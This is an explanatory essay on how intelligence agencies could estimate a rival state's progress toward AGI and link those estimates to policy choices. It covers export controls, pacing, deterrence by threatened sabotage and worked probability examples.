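# How intelligence agencies could assess foreign progress toward AGI and connect those assessments to policy

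## What an estimate of a rival's AI progress is, and who is told to make one

An intelligence estimate is an agency's written judgement about something it cannot observe directly. The agency states how likely it thinks the judgement is to be right and how much it trusts the evidence. Governments have used estimates for decades to assess foreign armies, leaders' plans and weapons programmes. Foreign artificial intelligence is a newer subject, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is newer still. AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

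One state wants to know how close a rival state, including its companies and laboratories, is to AGI, and the rival keeps some of the relevant information secret. A false alarm may lead the first state to spend heavily or provoke a crisis for nothing, while a missed warning leaves it less time to respond. Most public writing on the problem treats the United States as the assessor and China as the rival, but officials in Beijing would face the same difficulties in assessing laboratories in California.

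### AGI has no agreed threshold

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that matter to an estimator. DefenseScoop (2025), a defence technology news site, used IBM's description of AGI as a hypothetical stage at which a machine equals or outdoes human thinking "across any task". That is a stricter standard than "nearly all tasks". If a rival's system outdoes specialists at mathematics and programming but loses track of office projects that run for months, it is not AGI under IBM's wording but might be under the looser one. Neither wording specifies the tasks, the pass mark, or whether the machine has to beat an average adult or the best specialist.

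Two analysts who define AGI differently can agree on every fact in the file and still give dates years apart for when the rival will reach it. Nobody can score their estimates afterwards, because each can argue that the rival has or has not reached AGI. A minister who pictures AGI as a machine that could plan a war will also react to the term differently from one who pictures advanced office software.

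Quantum computing shows how a clear threshold helps an estimator. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the yearly public survey from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), states that no country has built a "cryptographically relevant" quantum computer, meaning one that could break the encryption now in use. The intelligence agencies can be that definite because the definition refers to a task. An estimator working on AI can likewise ask whether a rival's system can do a specific task, such as completing a month-long research project unaided.

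### Four questions inside "progress"

"How close is China to AGI?" combines four separate questions: what China's AI systems can do now, what resources it has, what it intends, and when AGI might arrive.

Present capability is the easiest of these to observe, at least for models the rival has released, since anyone with access can test them. Analysts can try to count resources (chips, electricity, money, trained people), but a count shows only what the rival could attempt. Intention is harder to assess, because a government may own many chips and have no plan to use them for AGI, and a company may pursue AGI while its government cares mainly about factories.

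The arrival date is a different sort of question because the rival does not know the answer either. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, drew a related distinction in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 the office had to judge whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent wrote that the answer was either knowable but poorly known, or unknowable because Soviet leaders had not yet decided. The arrival date of AGI depends on how research turns out as well as on decisions not yet made, so even complete access to Beijing's documents would not reveal it.

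When agencies write about older technologies, they distinguish what a country has now, what it could build by a given date, and whether it has decided to build it. In the 2026 assessment they wrote that Iran, before that year's war, had space-launch vehicles from which it could develop a usable intercontinental missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so". In public arguments about AI, people often confuse these questions, mistaking a published ambition for a capability or a large purchase of chips for a decision to build AGI.

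### From a requirement to an estimate

The work starts with a collection requirement, a formal instruction to agencies about which information to gather. A useful requirement is narrow enough that a collector knows what to look for. "Find out whether any Chinese laboratory has stopped publishing its training methods, and when" is more useful than "report on Chinese AI," which gives a collector almost nothing to act on.

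A requirement of that kind relies on an indicator, meaning an observable fact that is more likely if the rival is close to AGI than if it is not. Chinese leaders would praise AI in speeches whether or not a laboratory was near a breakthrough, so the speeches indicate very little. In an invented example, an analyst puts the chance that a laboratory is within a year of AGI at 10 per cent. She thinks a laboratory that close would go silent with a probability of 60 per cent, and one further off with a probability of 20 per cent. If the laboratory goes silent, the odds that it is close triple, from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, because silence is three times as likely from a laboratory that is close. Her estimate rises to 25 per cent, which is a real change but still far from proof.

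Collectors then gather what they can from satellites, intercepts, human sources and open publications. Analysts weigh the results and write a draft. By Kent's account, his office drafted a national estimate from the agencies' written contributions, some twenty regional experts revised the draft, and a board presided over the near-final version. The modern counterpart of Kent's office is the National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI, which prepared the 2026 assessment with the other agencies.

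In 1951, Kent's office called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility" in an estimate. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. To prevent such confusion, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive known as ICD 203, now requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two parallel sets of terms, in which each term is tied to a range of probabilities.

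| Chance | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |

The analyst assessing the silent laboratory would have changed the estimate from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", a difference a hurried reader could easily miss.

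Analysts state their confidence in a judgement separately from its likelihood. Confidence concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement, and agencies usually grade it high, moderate or low. An analyst may have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a rival has a 50 per cent chance of reaching some AI milestone in two years, because the second figure rests on a few papers and a rumour. ICD 203 forbids stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, since readers confuse them. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own graduate school, trace the duty to state confidence partly to the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, whose drafters used confidence language without explaining it. Congress wrote the duty into law in 2004, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in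 2007.

ODNI also tells analysts to name, where appropriate, the indicators that would change how uncertain a major judgement is. This may be the directive's most useful rule for AGI, because analysts who give a wide range of dates can still tell policymakers which observations would narrow it.

### Who does what

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the intelligence agencies, sets their collection priorities and is responsible for national estimates. The DNI also co-leads a White House AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and has its own analysts, who draw on every kind of evidence.

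The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its AI work so far leans toward protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that Congress used the fiscal year 2026 defence act to tell the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by other states. The NSA also has a part in a secret benchmark for deciding which models count as "frontier", or most advanced, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

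The Defense Department includes the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign armed forces. Since September 2025 the department has used "Department of War" as a second name, so recent orders use the title "Secretary of War". The Commerce Department has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is not an intelligence agency. Its staff test AI models, including Chinese ones, and can publish what they find about present capability. They have no spies or satellites to look for models that a rival has not released.

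### The orders now in force

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is best known for its attack on regulation, and the White House summarised it that way in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The plan also recommended that the intelligence agencies collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, in collaboration with the Energy Department, CAISI and White House offices, and that CAISI help assess what adversaries' AI systems can do. These were only recommendations, and they did not specify what product the work should lead to or which decisions it should inform.

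In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress kept the idea in the defence act but dropped "General" from the committee's name (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The act became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee.

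The co-chairs are the Pentagon's Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer. The other named members are the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget) and the department's chief AI officer. The Secretary may add others from within the department. The CIA, ODNI and the Commerce Department have no guaranteed seat. Only one named member, the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security, has intelligence as a main job, while most of the others command forces or buy equipment.

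Three of the committee's six duties concern the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI, and the other three relate to estimates. The members must analyse how technologies that could lead to AGI are expected to develop, from today's frontier models to new chip designs and "neuromorphic" computers, whose design imitates the brain. They must assess where adversaries are heading with AI "across various time horizons", including any pursuit or development of AGI. They must also study the threat from adversaries' use of such systems and propose defences. Together, the duties touch on all four of the questions above, including the arrival date.

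Congress defined only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" in the section, not AGI, so the committee will have to choose its own threshold for AGI or report without one. That choice could sharply change its findings.

The committee must meet at least every three months. The Deputy Secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, though the more interesting material may be in a classified annex. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, and the section does not require a second report. It is unclear whether the committee has met. If the Secretary kept to the timetable, it should have met at least twice by early December 2026, but the act does not require the department to announce meetings, and no announcement had been found by then. There is still interest in Congress, where an amendment filed in the U.S. House (2026) in June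 proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the Pentagon.

The broadest instruction to the intelligence agencies is the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 and which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security. Most of it is about getting AI to American soldiers and analysts, but one paragraph directs the DNI to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", along with foreign AI applications and policies, where they threaten American security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State is to work out how to share the findings with allies.

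The memorandum defines the "AI technology stack" broadly to include chips, servers, cloud services, data, models and applications, which covers resources and present capability well. Foreign AI policies give some evidence of intention. AGI does not appear in the public text, nor does any request for a forecast. The paragraph has no deadline, although most of the duties around it are due within 90 or 120 days. The public text raises the priority of a whole field but leaves someone else to decide what the government needs to know about it. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may contain more specific questions.

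The president ordered two lesser measures that could affect the quality of the answers: a training curriculum meant to keep staff informed about frontier AI, and a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies can call on. Both address a weakness in expertise, since an analyst who does not know how laboratories train models will struggle to tell a sign of progress from noise.

### What the agencies have published about China's AI

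The agencies have published little so far. ODNI released the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March, before NSPM-11. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that AI features far more prominently in it than in the 2024 and 2025 editions. The agencies call China "the most capable competitor" in AI and write that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. They write that China has a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and growing partnerships abroad, and that it is driving adoption at scale.

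The AI section ranks capability without measuring the distance between first and second. It lists resources without quantities and describes intention as a goal with a target year. It doesn't address when China might reach AGI or use the term. It also contains none of the likelihood terms from ICD 203 and no statement of confidence, although the document's pages on missiles use "probably" and "almost certainly" freely. The assessment looks mainly at the coming year, and the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more in classified form, so these omissions are weak evidence about what the agencies privately believe.

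The 2025 edition did attach a likelihood to China's AI plans. As Dawn quoted it, China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" to become the most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" here means a 95 to 99 per cent likelihood that the strategy exists, not that it will succeed, and leading in AI is different from achieving AGI.

### "Super Intelligence" in official texts

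American documents from late 2026 onward are also easy to misread because Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The White House announced the change in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In the industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and so something past AGI. But as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. An official reference to "Chinese Super Intelligence" could therefore refer to ordinary AI software, such as a translation app.

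The change applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a new definition for Congress. Statutes keep the old term, so the Pentagon committee is still by law an "Artificial Intelligence" committee, though its January report may well use both terms. Agencies also comply unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a programme as an effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. Someone following official statements on Chinese AI has to search for both terms, and should not read either as a claim that a machine has surpassed people.

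## Working backwards from a policy choice to the intelligence it needs

The public text of NSPM-11 names no decision that intelligence on foreign AI should inform. To fill that gap, officials can name a decision they face, and the agencies can work backwards from it to the facts they need to look for. Instead of gathering what it can about Chinese AI and hoping some of it will prove useful, an agency then has a reason to pursue some facts over others, which it needs because satellites, linguists and informants are scarce.

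### Six steps

Suppose an official must decide whether to tighten export controls, the rules that limit foreign buyers' access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The official and the agencies would take six steps.

1. Name the choice and the alternative to it. "What should we do about Chinese AI?" is not a choice, but "tighten the chip rules this year or leave them alone" is.
2. State what would have to be true for the choice to be right. Tighter rules make sense if a shortage of chips is holding Chinese laboratories back, and if the rules would deepen the shortage faster than smugglers and Chinese factories could relieve it.
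3. Turn those conditions into questions that have answers, such as how many advanced chips reached Chinese laboratories through smugglers last year.
4. Find indicators. A laboratory short of chips might ration its customers' access or postpone a model. Laboratories do both for other reasons too, so analysts need a rough idea of how often they would see these signs without a shortage.
5. Assign collection. Open-source analysts can follow prices and company accounts. Counting smuggled chips takes customs officers, informants and perhaps intercepted messages between dealers.
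6. Fix in advance what finding would change the choice. The official might decide that a new enforcement effort is worthwhile if smugglers supply more than a fifth of the chips, and write that figure down before seeing the estimate.

Officials have a reason to skip the sixth step, since it commits them. If they skip it, they can read any answer as support. For example, they could argue for tighter controls if the smuggling figure is low, because the controls are working, or if it is high, because the controls have gaps.

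### Five policies and what each depends on

Governments have at least five broad ways to respond to a rival's progress. They can speed up their own AI development, restrict the rival's access to chips, or threaten to sabotage a rival project that comes too close to dominance. They can also pace development, which means deliberately slowing its riskiest parts, alone or under an agreement. Finally, they can tighten security at their own laboratories to reduce leaks. The table applies the steps to each policy, with the United States as the assessor. The findings in the last column are illustrative.

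| Policy | What would have to be true | Question for the agencies | Indicator, and who could collect it | Finding that would count against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | AGI is near, sole control of it would bring a lasting advantage, and the rival is racing or soon will | Is the rival putting its best people and chips into AGI or into products? | A laboratory moves chips from paying customers to one long training run (CIA, NSA) | The rival is many years away, or is not trying |
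| Export controls | Chips are the rival's bottleneck, and smugglers and domestic factories cannot make up the loss | Where do its chips come from, and how many would a new rule cut off? | Black-market prices, factory output, smuggling cases (Commerce Department, CIA, open sources) | The rival's gains come mostly from copied outputs or better algorithms |
| Threatened sabotage | Each side can spot a dangerous project in time, tell it from ordinary business and disable it | Has the rival handed its AI research over to AI systems? | New results arrive faster while the research staff shrinks (human sources, NSA) | In trials, analysts mistake commercial data centres for dangerous projects |
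| Pacing or an agreement | The rival would slow down too, and neither side could hide a project big enough to matter | Would its leaders accept limits, and could they cheat unseen? | Private remarks that match public ones; undeclared data centres (CIA, satellites) | A covert project could stay hidden long enough to overtake |
| Tighter security at home | The rival's progress depends heavily on what it takes from American laboratories | How much of its progress starts in those laboratories? | Break-ins, and bulk querying of American models (companies, NSA, CAISI) | The rival keeps pace after the leaks close |

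A date for the rival's AGI would answer only part of the first row. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the policy, sets out the assumptions behind the case for speeding up, including that whoever controls AGI alone gains a decisive strategic advantage and that some other state is racing or probably will. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives reasons to doubt both. A state with AGI might fail to turn it into wealth or military strength at a tolerable cost, and AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but not yet the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. If agencies report only a date, officials will rely on their own assumptions about how much advantage AGI brings and what the rival intends. Players in a crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* noticed the same gap and wanted the government to be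 able to judge quickly whether AGI brings a durable first-mover advantage.

Some facts bear on several policies. In an interview published as Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months. He attributed much of China's closeness to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and thought the lead would be closer to 18 months without it. If that is right, distillation removes between half and two thirds of the potential American lead, and an official with a limited budget should seriously consider blocking it before adding another chip rule. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying the models it sells. An agency would want its own estimate, which it could get by watching whether Chinese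 models fall behind after American companies cut off bulk users, as the last row of the table suggests.

The reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shows what happens when nobody has done the second step beforehand. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recalls that the release set off talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a fall in American technology shares. Some people took it as a reason to speed up, while several analysts argued that it strengthened the case for export controls. Later analysis suggested that observers could have predicted the model's performance by extending existing trends. An official who had already written down what export controls had to achieve could have judged the release against that standard.

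Barnett and Scher (2025) ask in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, "What do successful export controls need to accomplish?" They also list ways controls might backfire. For example, a shortage of chips might push Chinese engineers toward more efficient algorithms or persuade Chinese firms to build their own chip supply. An analyst who finds a Chinese laboratory doing more with fewer chips therefore can't tell from that alone whether the controls are working or backfiring. She would need to know how fast the laboratory would have progressed with all the chips it wanted.

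### Threatened sabotage and the problem of seeing in time

Threatened sabotage is the hardest of the five policies to support with good enough intelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in 2025 as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAIM, if one state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert tampering and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Each state expects this, so it holds back from making such a bid.

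IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims in the proposal. The descriptive claim is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because rivals would threaten or sabotage the attempt. The normative claim is that the safest path is for the United States and China to raise their capabilities slowly together under that threat, and that people should try to bring this about. The two claims lead to different collection requirements. To test the descriptive claim, American agencies would look for Chinese preparations to attack American laboratories. The normative claim holds only if both governments can judge each other's progress accurately, year after year.

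AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why that accuracy is doubtful. Compute, chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a laboratory can also advance through a new algorithm or model design that leaves no visible physical trace. Progress may come in bursts shorter than the time an agency needs to notice, check and report it. The work to be monitored is spread over many companies and sites. Spying can also provoke a rival, because an intruder measuring the rival's progress looks much like one stealing its work.

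Either error could do serious harm. In the essay's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is advancing rapidly, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States sabotages the data centres and China retaliates. In the example of a missed warning, spies fail to notice a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. An American official who fears a missed warning more than a false alarm will attack on weak evidence, and an official in Beijing can anticipate this and attack earlier.

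Defenders of MAIM offer a partial answer in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that the most plausible route to dominance is "intelligence recursion", or AI research done by AI systems without human researchers. If they are right, analysts could look for one change in how a laboratory works and ignore most of the industry. That change would not be easy to see, because the automated researchers would run on the same chips, in the same buildings, as a customer-service chatbot. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned about human extinction from AI, objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that states cannot monitor them.

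MAIM also conflicts with the policy in the last row of the table. Barnett and Scher, who work at the same institute, point out that a sabotage standoff needs laboratories secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to see each other's progress. A government that hardens its laboratories against Chinese spies also makes it harder for China to confirm that the government isn't making a bid for dominance. Officials who favour both policies have to decide how much they want China to see.

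### Pacing and the length of the lead

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, comes closest to the sixth step in its August 2026 plan for pacing. IFP was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for pacing automated AI research. It thought "pacing" was too vague to act on and proposed an "if-then" version. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and compute toward spreading existing AI or making further automation safer.

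Those thresholds concern American companies, but a decision to slow down also depends on an estimate of foreign progress, because a country that slows down alone uses up its lead. By Chhabra's figures, the United States could stop for six to nine months before China caught up, if China kept its pace. An 18-month lead would allow a much longer programme of safety research. IFP therefore pairs pacing with measures to extend the lead, including stricter chip controls and action against distillation. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's cooperation, and American diplomats to work out risk guidelines and preparations for verification with China. An official considering an agreement would ask the agencies how large a covert project they could miss, and for how long. If they could miss a large one for a year, a nine-month lead would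 not be enough protection against cheating.

### Published proposals that resemble the method

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from an unusual decision. In her scenario, the leaders of a single government-run AGI project must repeatedly decide whether to continue or pause. She fears they would take needless risks if they wrongly believed the race was close, much as an exaggerated fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. So she proposes an Intelligence and Scenario Planning Division to track adversaries, above all China. It would monitor how much electricity data centres draw from the grid, measure how far smuggling undermines export controls, and keep lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers.

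The division would sit apart from the teams building AGI, possibly as an office in the Defense Department, because builders who want to go faster have a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is. But separation could make the division miss real signs of progress, since the builders are the people most likely to recognise them. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges a similar difficulty with her proposal for a separate team to monitor the project's risks, citing a 1983 National Research Council report which warned that splitting risk assessors from risk managers could stop them talking to each other. She would keep the two groups separate but have them meet frequently, which seems sensible here too. A separate division might still develop its own bias, since a threatening rival helps to justify its budget.

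Its other job would be to write plans for five crises, each as detailed as the plan the United States kept for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. The crises are a pause in the American project because of catastrophic risk, a threat of military action from a nuclear-armed adversary, a Chinese AGI that exists or is about to, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and an attempted coup by people inside the project. In a pause, she says, the government should tell China, offer verifiable evidence of the danger and open talks on a treaty. The plan for a Chinese AGI would come into force on "compelling evidence", but she doesn't define that threshold, which is the one the agencies would most need.

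The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, works in the opposite direction in *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, its memo to the incoming Trump administration. The memo recommends regular technology "net assessments", which compare American and foreign capabilities to find gaps. The National Intelligence Council and a new office for economic security and emerging technology would prepare them with help from American and allied companies. Officials would brief Congress and the public every year, alongside the Annual Threat Assessment. The council's analysis would then set collection priorities for the CIA, the NSA, the Treasury and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images.

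The comparison is valuable because an official can't learn from a report on China's chips alone whether the United States is ahead, or by how much. But the memo starts with technology, moves to gaps and then collection, and reaches the policy choice last. Analysts doing a net assessment might find that China leads in some kind of robot, and agencies might then spy more on robots whether or not any American decision depended on them. Officials could fix this by naming, for each gap, the decision that would change if it grew or closed.

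Barnett and Scher give the longest list of questions, about 400 of them, sorted by how governments might respond to advanced AI. To measure the American lead, they ask how good China's best chips are, how many its factories can make, how much money and compute its companies have, and how likely Chinese projects are to obtain American model weights. They mark some tasks as suited to governments, including tracking data centres, watching for experts who vanish from public life or stop publishing, and finding out whether the load on a nearby power grid can reveal a training run. They also suggest obtaining foreign models, possibly by espionage, to test them.

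Barnett and Scher think a race for AGI is extremely dangerous and favour an international halt, but they call research into other actors' capabilities essential under every scenario they consider. This suggests that some questions are worth answering whichever policy a government chooses. However, their list of 400 questions does not specify which answers would lead a government to switch from one scenario to another, so an agency could work through them all and still leave an official unsure what to do.

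CNAS recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that leading models cross. It also recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI. If officials ran the exercise before choosing what to track, they could learn which thresholds would prompt them to act.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how a policy choice determines an indicator's value. A government can speed up its AGI programme or hold back. Speeding up brings a loss of 20 units, which covers the money and the added risk of an accident, whether or not the rival is close to AGI. Holding back brings no loss if the rival is more than a year from AGI, but a loss of 100 units if it is within a year. For simplicity, speeding up prevents the entire 100-unit loss.

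If *p* is the probability that the rival is within a year, holding back has an expected loss of 100 × *p*. That exceeds 20 when *p* is above the threshold of 20 per cent. The agencies' starting estimate is 10 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 10, so the government holds back.

Now the agencies find an indicator that would appear in 60 per cent of cases where the rival is close (its hit rate) and in 15 per cent of cases where it isn't (its false-alarm rate). In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 100, and the indicator would appear in 60 of those and in 135 of the other 900. So 60 of the 195 alarms, or 31 per cent, would be right. That is above the threshold, so an alarm changes the choice.

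The indicator's value is the difference between the government's expected losses with and without it. With the indicator, the government speeds up in 195 cases, losing 20 each time, and holds back in the rest, losing 100 in each of the 40 cases where the rival was close but no alarm came. Those losses total 3,900 plus 4,000, or 7.9 per case. Without the indicator the loss was 10 per case, so the indicator is worth 2.1 units per case, and the government should pay no more than that for it.

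A noisier indicator with the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent would appear 420 times in 1,000, and only 60 of those alarms would be right. It would raise the probability to 14 per cent. The government would hold back, as it would have without the indicator, so the indicator would have no value for this decision.

| Indicator | Probability after an alarm | Choice after an alarm | Expected loss |
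|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% (no alarm) | Hold back | 10 |
| 60% hits, 40% false alarms | 14% | Hold back | 10 |
| 60% hits, 20% false alarms | 25% | Speed up | 8.8 |
| 60% hits, 15% false alarms | 31% | Speed up | 7.9 |
| Never wrong | 100% | Speed up | 2 |

The row with 20 per cent false alarms corresponds to the earlier example of the silent laboratory, and that silence would be enough to change this choice. With a hit rate of 60 per cent, an indicator is useful here only if its false-alarm rate is below about 27 per cent. Even an indicator that was never wrong would be worth only 8 units, so the government should spend no more than that on answering the question.

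Analysts will have trouble estimating both rates, but the hit rate will be harder. They can estimate the false-alarm rate from past cases in which a laboratory went silent or bought a huge number of chips and no AGI followed within the year. They have no agreed cases for the hit rate, so they have to reason about what a laboratory near AGI would probably do. Officials, not analysts, should judge how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An official who put the harm from a missed warning at 400 instead of 100 would have a threshold of 5 per cent and would speed up on the starting estimate alone.

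### Counting one source twice

Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen tells a friend that her laboratory is close to AGI. The friend tells an allied intelligence service and a journalist, and a diplomat later repeats the newspaper story in a cable. The CIA now has three reports that all originate with the engineer.

If the engineer's remark is as weak as the noisy indicator, an engineer is one and a half times as likely to make it at a laboratory that is close as at one that isn't. Counted once, the remark raises the probability from 10 to 14 per cent. An analyst who treats the allied report and the newspaper story as independent multiplies the odds by one and a half a second time and gets 20 per cent, which is the threshold. Counting the cable as well raises the estimate to 27 per cent, and the government speeds up even though all three reports come from one conversation.

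Counting one source twice causes a larger error when the evidence is stronger. Two independent reports, each as good as the indicator with 15 per cent false alarms, would raise the estimate from 10 per cent to 64 per cent. If both came from one person, the estimate should rise only to 31 per cent. A government might speed up at 31 per cent and consider sabotage at 64 per cent. Analysts avoid this error by tracing each report back to whoever first saw or heard what it describes, which is slow and sometimes impossible when an ally won't name its source.

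### Should a government plan without the estimate?

The method depends on estimates being good enough to act on, and there are serious reasons to doubt that they can be. CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable. If so, agencies may have nothing definite to detect, and an official who waits for a probability to cross 20 per cent could act too late. The alternative is to choose policies that do well whatever the estimate is.

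Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, develop this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think a dangerous race is being driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep US options open afterwards. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* takes a similar position against MAIM, proposing mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

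In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that officials in past administrations could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take. Since nobody can know AI's exact path, they want leaders to prepare for difficult cases now and be ready to adapt. On this view, agencies that argue over whether a probability is 10 or 14 per cent are using time that planners need.

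The invented numbers show how strong this case can be. Suppose a package of protective measures adds 2 units of loss whatever happens, but halves the loss if the rival is close. A government that adopts it and otherwise holds back has an expected loss of 2 plus 5, or 7. That is less than the 7.9 it would expect if it relied on the good indicator instead, and it requires no intelligence collection. The package also raises the threshold for speeding up from 20 to 40 per cent, because there is less left to lose. An alarm that lifts the estimate to 31 per cent would then not change the government's decision to hold back.

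The result depends on the package being cheap. If it costs 6 units instead of 2, the expected loss is 11, which is worse than doing nothing. The government should then buy it only if the chance of a close rival is above 12 per cent, so it would then need to estimate that chance. Some measures are cheap. IFP recommends only steps that impose low costs or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove small, such as better defences against cyberattacks and disease. Resilience against a rival's military AI is likely to cost far more.

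Protective measures also leave some of the danger in place, so warning still has some value. With the 2-unit package already in place, an indicator with a 60 per cent hit rate and only a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise the estimate to 57 per cent after an alarm and cut the expected loss from 7 to 6.1. A protected government gains less from intelligence than an unprotected one and needs it to be more accurate.

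The proposals also rely on warning. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to counter rapidly changing enemy capabilities requires somebody to find out what those capabilities are. Chorev and Predd want leaders to adapt as events unfold, which they can do only if they notice the events. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should have plans ready for contingencies, including a technological surprise in which China gets ahead. Somebody has to watch for the events that would trigger such a plan. Assuming the worst about the rival is also risky, because a government that always supposes China is a year from AGI will tend to race, which Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid.

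It makes sense for governments to adopt cheap protections without waiting for an estimate. Better locks on laboratory doors, for example, need very little foreign intelligence to justify them. Governments can then save scarce intelligence collection for choices that are expensive or hard to reverse, most clearly sabotage and an all-out race.

### Looking for support for a decision already made

Working backwards risks politicisation, the bending of an intelligence judgement toward a policy that its readers or authors prefer. If an official asks what would have to be true for speeding up to be right, an ambitious manager may hear a request to show that it is true. Collectors then look for signs that China is racing to build AGI and find some, because a large AI industry produces many. They do not report on the laboratories working on shopping apps, because nobody asked about them. Analysts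 end up with many alarming reports and no record of how often such signs appear when there is no race.

The worry is realistic because the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo also recommends "strategic declassification", the selective release of assessments of foreign threats, partly to build support at home and abroad for American policy. An analyst who knows her comparison of the two countries may be used this way has a reason to make the rival look stronger. The DNI, who oversees the estimates and co-leads the White House AI task force, has to keep those roles separate.

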